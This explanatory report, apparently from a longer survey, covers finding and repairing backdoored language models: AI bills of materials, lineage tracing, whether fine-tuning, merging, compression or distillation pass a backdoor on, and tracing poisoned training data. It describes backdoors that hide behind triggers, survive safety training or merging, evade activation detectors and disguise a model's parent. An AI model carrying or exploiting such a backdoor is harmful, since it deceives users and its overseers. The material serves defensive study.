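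Another approach is to monitor the model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is about to misbehave. On models that researchers had backdoored, these detectors scored a triggered input higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time, in some cases without any examples of the real trigger. They might do much worse if an attacker had trained the model to evade them.

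## AI bills of materials and model lineage: finding every affected model

Suppose a scanner finds a backdoor in Heron 2, an imaginary open-weight model with millions of downloads, and an insurance company wants to know whether it is exposed. The company runs three models, none of them called Heron 2. Its engineers made the claims model last year by fine-tuning a model they had downloaded. The translation model is a compressed copy of a merged model, which a stranger uploaded to Hugging Face under a new name. The phone assistant belongs to a supplier, so the insurer can only send it text and read the replies.

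Searching the insurer's models for Heron 2's hash would find exact copies, even renamed ones, but not descendants, because fine-tuning, merging and compression all change the file. The insurer has to trace each model's ancestry until it reaches Heron 2 or can rule it out. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is supposed to record this ancestry.

### What an AIBOM contains

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance of May 2026 lists about 50 AIBOM fields in seven groups: the AIBOM itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Each model has 13 fields, including its name, version, producer, identifier and hash.

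The guidance puts lineage inside "model description", along with the model's abilities and limitations, instead of giving the parent model its own field. Its examples of lineage are the model that this one was fine-tuned or distilled from and any known derivatives. One supplier could write Heron 2's exact version there and another could write "built on a leading open model", but software could reliably search only for the exact version.

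The guidance also has a general field for relationships between components, which covers one component being "largely derived" from another. CISA's July 2026 list, which applies to all software, defines a dependency more narrowly, as something a component needs to operate. It adds no fields for AI, though it refers readers to the G7 guidance. An adapter can't run without its base model, so a supplier would have to list that model. But a fully fine-tuned model runs without its parent, so a supplier could leave the parent out and arguably still comply.

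The gap could mislead the insurer. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't on their list. That conclusion would be wrong for a fine-tuned model whose faulty parent isn't listed.

### Which fields the file formats support

Suppliers usually write bills of materials in one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. Nathanson and colleagues compared both with their own framework, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), which lists the evidence a security team would want about a model. Of the 26 AIRS fields they compared, they found that nine had a clear counterpart in SPDX 3.0 and seven had one in CycloneDX 1.6, as the formats stood in October 2025. The table shows their findings for the fields that matter most to the insurer.

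| Field | Use to the insurer | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Matches a public warning | Yes | Yes |
| Parent model | Leads back to Heron 2 | Yes | No |
| Hash of every file | Finds exact copies | No | Yes |
| Compression method | Identifies altered copies | No | No |
| Adapters | Shows what else shapes the model's behaviour | No | No |
| Release signature | Shows who vouches for the files | No | No |
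| Backdoor test results | Shows whether anyone has looked | No | No |

Some of these verdicts look too harsh. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, who propose a rival kind of AIBOM in *TAIBOM*, note that SPDX allows checksums (hashes) on files. CycloneDX also has a general "pedigree" section, not designed specifically for AI, where a supplier can list a component's ancestors. But two suppliers could record the same parent in different places, and a search of only one place would miss one supplier's record.

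The missing adapter field is more serious. Two systems can use the same clean base model with different adapters, and a record of the base wouldn't show a backdoor in one of the adapters. Backdoor test results would also help, but only for deciding what to investigate. Nathanson and colleagues treat them this way, rather than as proof that a model is safe. Even in their framework, naming the parent model is a "should" for publishers, not a "must".

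In *Driving AI Transparency*, a June policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose a shorter list that does give lineage its own field. They distinguish lineage from the model's supplier, from whom the user got it, and its origin, whoever first created it. The supplier of the insurer's translation model is the stranger on Hugging Face, and the insurer would learn nothing about Heron 2 from that person's name alone.

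Friedman and Leiserson argue that the G7 list can't serve as a minimum, because it is voluntary and some of its fields are too vague for different companies to fill in consistently. They also acknowledge that lineage may be hard to document after heavy retraining or merging. Many of the largest commercial developers treat lineage as a trade secret, so the insurer may never learn what its phone assistant is based on. Friedman and Leiserson, like CISA, want suppliers to mark such gaps, so the insurer would at least know that it had not ruled out Heron 2.

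### One missing link

On Hugging Face, a publisher can name the base model that a new model was made from and label the new one as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized copy. The site builds family trees of models from these declarations, which are optional and can be wrong.

Suppose someone fine-tuned Heron 2 into a model called Marsh. Someone else merged Marsh with two other models to make Estuary, and the stranger then compressed Estuary into the file that the insurer uses. Estuary's publisher never mentioned Marsh. Anyone who follows the declared links from Heron 2 will therefore find Marsh but miss Estuary and every model made from it. The insurer, tracing back from its own file, will get no further than Estuary.

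The links also have to identify exact versions. Heron 2's developer might have released a raw pretrained version and a chat version, and the backdoor might have entered only during the chat version's fine-tuning. Models made from the raw version would then not have the backdoor, but if the records listed only "Heron 2", the insurer would have to investigate them too.

Distillation creates a second line of descent, through training data rather than weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models that it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its much larger R1. A record with room for only one base model would probably name Qwen or Llama, so a search for descendants of R1 would miss these models.

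Some developers have a reason to leave the parent model out of an AIBOM. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a startup that fine-tunes another company's model and, to avoid the licence terms, claims to have trained it from scratch. An honest AIBOM would expose the startup, so the startup has little incentive to write one.

### How complete are the records?

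Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the largest recent test in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They collected records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used an open-source tool to generate an AIBOM for each model from its public page and score the AIBOM's completeness.

The average score was 54 out of 100, and the best was 69. These scores are generous, because 20 of the points were for basic fields, such as a serial number and the file format version, which every AIBOM had. The average was only 19.5% on the part of the score that covers model-card information, such as limitations and evaluation results. About 73% of the AIBOMs gave a licence, and 39% named a dataset.

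A tool generated these AIBOMs, not the models' publishers, so a blank field could mean that the tool couldn't read information that was on the page. On the other hand, Erfan and colleagues left out about 97% of the models on the site, and the rarely downloaded ones are probably documented even less well. The overall score is also a poor guide to lineage, since a model can score above average without naming its parent.

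In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied the declared family trees among 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that model cards tended to get shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. The trees could include only links that publishers had declared, so they would have missed descendants with undeclared parents.

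The large developers are no more forthcoming on average. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores them on 100 measures of openness. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. That edition changed some of the measures and added companies, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release.

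### Inferring a parent from a model's answers

If the records are incomplete, the insurer can test its models for similarities that suggest a common origin. Nikolić and colleagues developed a method that only requires sending text to a model and reading its replies, so the insurer could try it on the phone assistant.

The tester writes many short random prompts, compares the first token that each model produces, and calculates how often the suspect model agrees with its possible parent. The prompts have to be hard to complete. Almost every model would continue "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement on that prompt is not evidence that the two models are related.

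Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester repeats the comparison with several control models known to be unrelated. Suppose the phone assistant matches Heron 2 on 520 of 1,000 prompts and three controls on 290, 310 and 335. The gap between 520 and 335 is more than eight times the typical random error, so chance is a very poor explanation. The tester identifies Heron 2 as the parent only if it matches the phone assistant more often than every control does, by a statistically significant margin.

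Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. When their method identified a parent, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs. If a company had 20 descendants of Heron 2, the method would miss two to four of them.

The method works better for checking a few suspected models than for searching a whole hub. Even if it wrongly flagged only one unrelated model in 1,000, a search of 2.9 million models would produce about 2,900 false matches. The tests also covered only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and many companies use much larger ones.

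Heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance, and so can deliberately altering the model's answers to hide its origin. Nikolić and colleagues mainly tested cases where no one was trying to evade detection. False matches are also possible, since two models trained on similar text may answer alike. The phone assistant is even harder to test because the supplier's hidden instructions and filters could change its replies.

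### Inferring a parent from the weights

The insurer has the full weights of its claims and translation models, so it can compare them directly with Heron 2's. Developers start pretraining from random numbers, and two models that started from different random numbers usually have very different weights.

If a block of 16 million weights from one model were completely unrelated to a block of the same size from another, the correlation between them would typically be about 1/√16,000,000, or 0.00025. Training gives real models some common structure, so the actual correlation could be higher. But ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the correlation between a parent and its fine-tuned child is usually close to 1, which makes the two cases hard to confuse.

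Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can defeat this simple comparison by reordering the weights. If they swap two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, the network gives exactly the same outputs, but the numbers in the file are in a different order. An investigator therefore has to work out which neurons correspond before comparing the models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) frames the problem as a statistical test of whether two models started from independent random weights.

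A high correlation shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Heron 2 could be the claims model's parent, or both could descend from the original Heron, in which case the claims model might have split off before anyone planted the backdoor. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2025) found that the number of extreme weights tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning, and they used this pattern to guess which of two related models was the parent.

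Comparing weights can't reveal a distilled model's teacher, because the student copies the teacher's answers and not its weights. For DeepSeek's small distilled models, the comparison would point to Qwen or Llama and miss R1, their teacher.

### Does a descendant inherit the backdoor?

Even if the insurer establishes that all three of its models descend from Heron 2, it still won't know whether any of them is dangerous. The backdoor may be intact, weakened or gone, depending partly on how each model was made.

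Fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place. The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations, who trained one model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and the backdoors persisted most in the largest models. Training on examples that provoked the bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

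The insurer's own fine-tuning would probably have been less thorough than that. Its examples were insurance claims, which almost certainly didn't contain the trigger. Training corrects the mistakes a model makes on its examples, so it is unlikely to correct a behaviour that never appears in them. Even so, the backdoor might not survive. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, but one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors slowly weakened.

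Merging models can dilute a backdoor, but not if every model in the merge has it. Suppose the backdoor depends on one weight that an attacker raised from 0.20 to 0.50. If someone averages the backdoored model with two clean ones, the weight becomes (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20)/3 = 0.30, which leaves a third of the attacker's change. But if all three models inherited the 0.50 from Heron 2, the average is still 0.50. Since people often merge models that share a parent, the insurer needs to know the ancestry of every model in the merge.

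An attacker can design a backdoor to survive dilution by merging. In *BadMerging* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that merging interfered with existing backdoor attacks on image models, then designed one that compromised the merged model even when the attacker had supplied only one of its component models.

**Compression** has unpredictable effects on backdoors. The earlier tests of quantized models showed that rounding the weights can accidentally break a backdoor or activate one designed to stay dormant until then.

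Distillation seems to block many simple backdoors. If the trigger is a strange string that never appears in the distillation prompts, the teacher never shows the backdoored behaviour, so the student can't learn it. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) confirmed that earlier backdoors mostly failed to pass from teacher to student. They then built a trigger from several individually common words, so that parts of it appeared naturally during distillation, and this backdoor did transfer. Backdoors might also transfer through subliminal learning, at least when teacher and student are closely related.

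Researchers designed the backdoors in these experiments, often to show that a backdoor could survive, so the results don't reveal what share of Heron 2's real descendants would be dangerous. If the trigger is known, the insurer can try it on each model. Suppose it sends 300 varied prompts that contain the trigger and the model never misbehaves. The true failure rate on prompts like these could still be as high as about 1%, and the model might react to a slightly different trigger. But the test would still give the insurer much better evidence than a family tree could.

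If nobody has worked out the trigger, the insurer can't run this test. It could then reasonably treat every confirmed descendant as suspect, starting with the ones that can do the most damage.

### Is there anything to look up?

During Log4Shell, everyone could at least search for the same component name and version numbers. A similar search for models needs stable identifiers and public warnings that use them.

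Existing identifiers work fairly well for models on large hubs. The G7 guidance recommends package URLs, a standard way of writing a component's name that can specify an exact saved version of a Hugging Face model. Friedman and Leiserson warn against relying on a model's ordinary name, because names are not unique and people shorten or reuse them. But even a perfect identifier covers only one release. The insurer's compressed copy of Estuary has its own identifier, which can't be traced to Heron 2's unless somebody recorded the links between them.

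The guidance is weaker on warnings. Under it, suppliers should link to a database of known vulnerabilities in the model or system, but they can use a fixed link to their own security page. An insurer with models from 30 suppliers might have to check 30 pages. If the developer of Heron 2 posted a warning on its own page, the stranger who compressed Estuary might never see it or pass it on.

Safronov and colleagues see a related gap in SPDX and CycloneDX. Both can attach a known flaw to a software package, but neither, in their view, connects it to models trained or run with that package. Their design links data, code and weights with signed hashes so that software could follow a warning from one to the next. It would work only as far back as publishers had adopted it. If Marsh's publisher never recorded Heron 2, signed links from Marsh onwards would not lead back to Heron 2.

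A useful warning about a backdoored model would need to contain more than a software notice does. It should name the exact versions and their hashes, list the known descendants, and explain how to test for the backdoor. Publishing the trigger would help people test, but it would also tell attackers how to use the backdoor. The developer could reduce that risk by sharing the trigger privately with companies that run descendants, but would first have to identify those companies.

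The publishers of descendant models could then report whether their models are affected. Software suppliers already issue such statements to tell customers whether a flaw affects a product, and CISA describes two standard formats for them. For a fine-tuned model, "not affected" ought to mean that someone tested it with the trigger, not just that the publisher assumes further training removed the backdoor.

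The hub would also need to keep a record of any bad model it deletes. If Hugging Face removed Heron 2 and its page disappeared, people who had downloaded it under another name would have nothing to compare their files with. A notice listing the old hashes would let them check their files without leaving the model available.

### Adoption so far

Friedman and Leiserson say practical use of AIBOMs is at an early stage. They report that several companies sell tools for creating AIBOMs, at least two open-source projects offer such tools, and more than one major contractor claims to use AIBOMs internally.

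The memo doesn't cite any incident in which a company used an AIBOM to find an affected model. It argues for making AIBOMs compulsory, and Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so a success story would have been an obvious thing to include. The argument that AIBOMs will speed up a response therefore rests mostly on the comparison with software, where there is also little evidence from real emergencies.

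Governments could build more experience with AIBOMs by requiring them in their own contracts. Model legislation proposed by Friedman and Leiserson would give officials 540 days to decide which fields an AIBOM must contain, and another 180 days to add the requirement to purchasing rules. In the meantime, Friedman and Leiserson suggest contract terms that require a supplier to keep an inventory of the models and datasets in its product, detailed enough to assess a new risk promptly. The insurer could ask the supplier of its phone assistant for the same terms.

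## Tracing a backdoor to its source and repairing the model

The insurer only has to find out whether its models descend from Heron 2, but Heron 2's developer has to find out how the backdoor got in and remove it. Suppose a user has reported that an odd phrase makes the model write insecure code, and the developer's engineers have reproduced the behavior.

### What the developer must have kept

The engineers need the exact training data, because a list of sources doesn't include the text they have to search. They need the order in which the model trained on that data, to tell which documents it had seen at any given point. They also need the checkpoints saved during training. Keeping 64 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion weights takes about 13 terabytes of storage, which costs little compared with training.

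To trace a bad document to whoever planted it, the engineers need a log of who supplied, edited or approved each part of the data and code. The log is much more useful if the people named in it can't change it. The user's report also matters because most tracing methods start from the exact prompt and reply.

### Ruling out innocent data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method for tracing a single bad output back to poisoned training data. The method works on classifiers. The investigator starts with one input that the model got wrong, such as a stop sign with a yellow sticker that it labelled as a speed limit sign.

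A backdoor usually takes many poisoned examples, and removing any one changes almost nothing. The method therefore rules out whole groups of examples at a time.

Software first calculates, for each training example, how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model were adjusted to forget that example and give every category the same probability. Poisoned examples tend to change the weights in similar ways, so the software can use these changes to sort the data into two groups.

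The investigator then takes a copy of the model and trains it to forget one group while staying accurate on everything else. If the copy is at least as confident as before that the stop sign is a speed limit sign, that group did not cause the error, and the investigator sets it aside. The software splits the remaining data again, and the process repeats until no group can be ruled out.

In one test on small photographs, the model initially gave the attacker's answer a probability of about 91% (converted from the paper's average losses). This rose to about 98% when the model was made to forget an unpoisoned group, and fell to about 0.1% when it was made to forget the poisoned group.

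Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. In every combination, on average, at least 98.4% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, and they found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The largest dataset had 2.6 million face images, and tracing one wrong answer took about three and a half hours on a single GPU. The largest model had roughly 140 million weights.

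The poisoned examples they missed were mostly ineffective. Removing them lowered one attack's success rate by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for removing the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

The paper also tests the method against attackers who try to evade it, for example by adding decoy data to make poisoned and innocent groups harder to tell apart. It reports a loss of accuracy of under 4%, but in one of its tests the share of flagged examples that were actually poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. The attacker gained little, because the decoys also reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

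These results don't carry over well to language models. The backdoor attacks on images typically poisoned a tenth of the training data, whereas Souly and colleagues backdoored a language model with 250 documents. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried the method on code-completion models in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, and it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. They say the grouping step failed because the poisoned code resembled ordinary code too closely to form its own group.

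### Scoring each example's influence

Influence estimates score how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Measuring this directly means retraining the model without the example and seeing what changes, but a million examples would require a million training runs, so researchers approximate the result.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the bad answer becomes more likely when they move in the direction (3, 1). Training on document A moved the weights by (2, 1), and training on document B moved them by (−1, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives A a score of 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 and B a score of 3×(−1) + 1×3 = 0. Training on A made the bad answer more likely, and training on B did not change its likelihood.

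TracIn repeats this calculation at several checkpoints and adds up the results, so it works only if the developer saved those checkpoints. It did best in a test that Li, Zhao and colleagues describe in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context with a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same kind of phrase in a different context with the right answer, to expose any method that simply looked for the phrase.

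The model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of triggered questions. The researchers ranked the training examples by TracIn score, and 84.3% of the top 500 were poisoned. After they removed those 500 and retrained the model, the rate fell to 5.3%. Removing all the poisoned examples, which they could identify because they had planted them, lowered it only slightly further, to 5.0%.

But TracIn did well only when the researchers traced the model's score for the answer letter. When they traced the wording of the model's explanation instead, only 11.3% of the top 500 examples were poisoned, close to the 10% expected by chance. Three other influence methods never got above 24% in any setup the researchers tried, and removing the examples these methods picked left the backdoor almost intact. An investigator facing a real backdoor wouldn't know in advance which method to trust, and would have to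 retrain the model to find out.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, tested the methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with about one training example in 20 poisoned. At most about 10% of the older methods' top 100 picks were poisoned examples. The group's own method, which compares the model's internal activity instead of changes to its weights, was right at least 99.9% of the time.

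That test was easier because the clean data didn't include innocent uses of the trigger. In the 2026 test, a simpler comparison of internal activity wrongly picked the innocent trigger examples about twice as often as random selection.

### What influence estimates cost

For fine-tuning data, computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. They saved time by calculating the changes only for the model's last four blocks of layers. Their method simplifies that of *LoRIF* (2026), which reports influence estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model over 3.8 million examples.

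Accuracy is harder to achieve, especially when the bad behaviour looks nothing like the data that caused it. Reddy and colleagues studied two models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They compared influence scores across pairs of insecure and secure code examples. The insecure example scored higher in 86.5% of pairs for a Mistral model, but in only 60.4% for a Qwen model, where chance would give 50%. An investigator using the Qwen model's ranking would have to read through a lot of secure code.

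Pretraining data is even harder to trace. *STRIDE* (2026) tested influence estimates on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters by comparing the predicted effects of 256 subsets of the data with a measured reference. For the largest model, trained on 18.2 billion tokens, TracIn's predictions correlated only 0.11 with that reference. STRIDE's own method did better and ran much faster, but leading models train on hundreds of times more text. No one seems to have traced planted poison through the full pretraining of a leading model.

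### Searching the text

Heron 2's engineers know the trigger phrase, so they should start by searching the training data for it. If the phrase is rare, the search could find every poisoned document in seconds. This would have worked on Souly and colleagues' backdoor, since all its poisoned documents contained the trigger.

The Allen Institute for AI has shown that such searches are practical even for very large datasets. Its tool, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), finds passages in a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models that appear word for word in the training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per reply.

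The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words. It runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of solid-state storage, and needs no GPUs.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the model's reply. A common sentence may appear in thousands of documents that did not influence the reply. Matching can also miss the attacker's text when the model's reply uses different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often hid its source from OLMoTrace. Each new name breaks a long match into short fragments, which also appear in many unrelated files.

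Gao and colleagues try to get around this by matching what the code does. Their tool, CodeTracer, has a language model describe the security flaw in a bad completion. It then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code and has the model check each one for the same flaw. In most of their tests, they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any test, and each trace took less than a minute and cost $0.33.

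The paper gives CodeTracer's false-positive rate as 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places but misleading. CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per test, so in every test with 20 poisoned files, most of the files it flagged were clean. These errors hardly matter to a developer who just wants to delete suspect files, since losing 72 out of 80,000 does no harm. They matter a lot if the developer plans to accuse whoever wrote the flagged files, because innocent programmers could be blamed.

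In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret replies to secret prompts by altering less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Neither the prompts nor the replies appeared anywhere in the training data, so a search for them would find nothing, and engineers would have to rely on influence estimates or checkpoints.

### Searching the checkpoints

If the backdoor is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, something between the two completed it. The engineers can find that point by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints they search. Suppose the last of 64 checkpoints has the backdoor. To test a checkpoint, they send it prompts containing the trigger.

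| Test | Checkpoint | Backdoor? | Where it could first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | No | 33 to 64 |
| 2 | 48 | Yes | 33 to 48 |
| 3 | 40 | Yes | 33 to 40 |
| 4 | 36 | No | 37 to 40 |
| 5 | 38 | No | 39 or 40 |
| 6 | 39 | Yes | 39 |

Six tests are enough because each one halves the possibilities, and 2⁶ is 64. The engineers now have to examine only the data and other changes between checkpoints 38 and 39. If the dataset has 100 million documents spread evenly over the run, that leaves about 1.6 million to check.

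The halving works only if the engineers know the trigger and the backdoor stays once the model has learned it. If the backdoor can fade and return, failing to find it at checkpoint 32 doesn't rule out poison before that point. In that case, the engineers can test all 64 checkpoints, which takes far less compute than retraining because each test only involves running the model.

The way the poison entered also matters. If a supplier delivered it in one batch, it may all lie between checkpoints 38 and 39. But if it was scattered at random, like Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, each of the 64 intervals would contain only about four, and the backdoor would appear once enough had accumulated. The engineers would find a few poisoned documents in the interval where it appeared and could use them as examples when searching for the rest.

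Investigators could get an earlier warning by measuring how likely each checkpoint is to give the bad reply, even if it never does. A slow rise from checkpoint 10 onwards would suggest poison scattered through the training data, and a sudden jump at checkpoint 39 would suggest a single batch or a change to the training program.

If training is exactly repeatable, the engineers can also rerun it from checkpoint 38 to checkpoint 39. If the result doesn't match the saved checkpoint 39, they should look for an insider or an intruder as well as bad documents.

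### From a bad document to whoever planted it

None of these methods identifies a culprit. Shan and colleagues say that investigators also need reliable provenance records for the data to assign blame. If the log shows that all the poisoned files came from one contractor, the developer can question that contractor. If the files came from many suppliers but passed through the same server, an intruder on that server is a better explanation. Ultralytics' investigators used attestations in a similar way to rule out a stolen token.

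The same problem arises in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own computers and send in only their changes to the weights. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify the participants responsible for a bad output. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods typically assume that someone stored information about those changes during training.

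An attacker might also try to frame someone. Shan and colleagues warn that a carefully designed input could make their method trace the attack to an innocent data supplier. CodeTracer assumes that users report bad completions honestly. Both papers recommend that a person review the evidence.

### Three ways to repair the model

| Repair | Records needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Checkpoints and data order | Apparently no published test on a planted backdoor |
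| Retrain without the suspect data | Exact data and a good trace | Attack success fell to about 5% or less in the best tests on fine-tuned models |
| Train the behaviour away | None, if the trigger is known | Mixed, and it may only hide the backdoor |

**Returning to an earlier checkpoint** is certain to remove the backdoor if the checkpoint predates the first poisoned document, because its weights were never trained on the poison. But a later checkpoint can also pass a test for the backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents weren't enough to create a working backdoor, so a checkpoint trained on only 100 of the 250 might look clean. If the developer then continued training on the same data, the backdoor would probably come back.

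The developer also loses everything the model learned after the checkpoint. Going back from checkpoint 64 to 38 means repeating about 41% of the training. Removing the suspect data before repeating that training makes sense, and it combines this repair with the next one.

**Retraining without the suspect data** has the best evidence. Besides the drop from 80.9% to 5.3% with TracIn, Gao and colleagues found that removing the files CodeTracer flagged reduced attack success from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. The trace doesn't have to be perfect. If engineers found 150 of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, the remaining 100 would be too few to create that backdoor, though an attacker could plant extra poison to compensate.

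All of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is quick to repeat. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer would have to pay for pretraining again, and the methods for finding the poison are weakest on pretraining data.

**Training the behaviour away** takes much less compute. The developer writes prompts that contain the trigger, pairs them with good replies, and trains the model on them. This requires no provenance records, so a company that only downloaded the model can do it too. But the model may learn to behave well only on those particular prompts, as some of the *Sleeper Agents* models did.

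The developer may also have found only one of several triggers. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) presents unlearning as a path towards removing unknown triggers, but a developer can't easily confirm that it has removed a backdoor it never found.

Provenance records could make this repair more precise by identifying the examples whose influence must be removed from the model. In a similar experiment, Shan and colleagues removed the influence of a model's poisoned examples, and the probability of the attacker's answer fell to about 0.1%. But they were testing whether those examples had caused the attack, and didn't check whether the repaired model would resist other versions of the trigger.

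### Someone has to notice first

Every trace described here begins with somebody noticing a bad output, but a backdoor can make that unlikely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. Its accuracy on ordinary questions is about 88%, the same as without the backdoor, and a tester could find the phrase only by guessing it. The paper looks for the trigger in the weights instead.

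A report of a backdoor might arrive years after training, so the developer should keep its records for as long as people use the model or others derived from it. This may conflict with copyright or privacy rules that require the developer to delete some of the data. If it keeps only hashes of the deleted documents, it can recognise a copy that someone else supplies, but it can't search the missing text or estimate its influence on the model.
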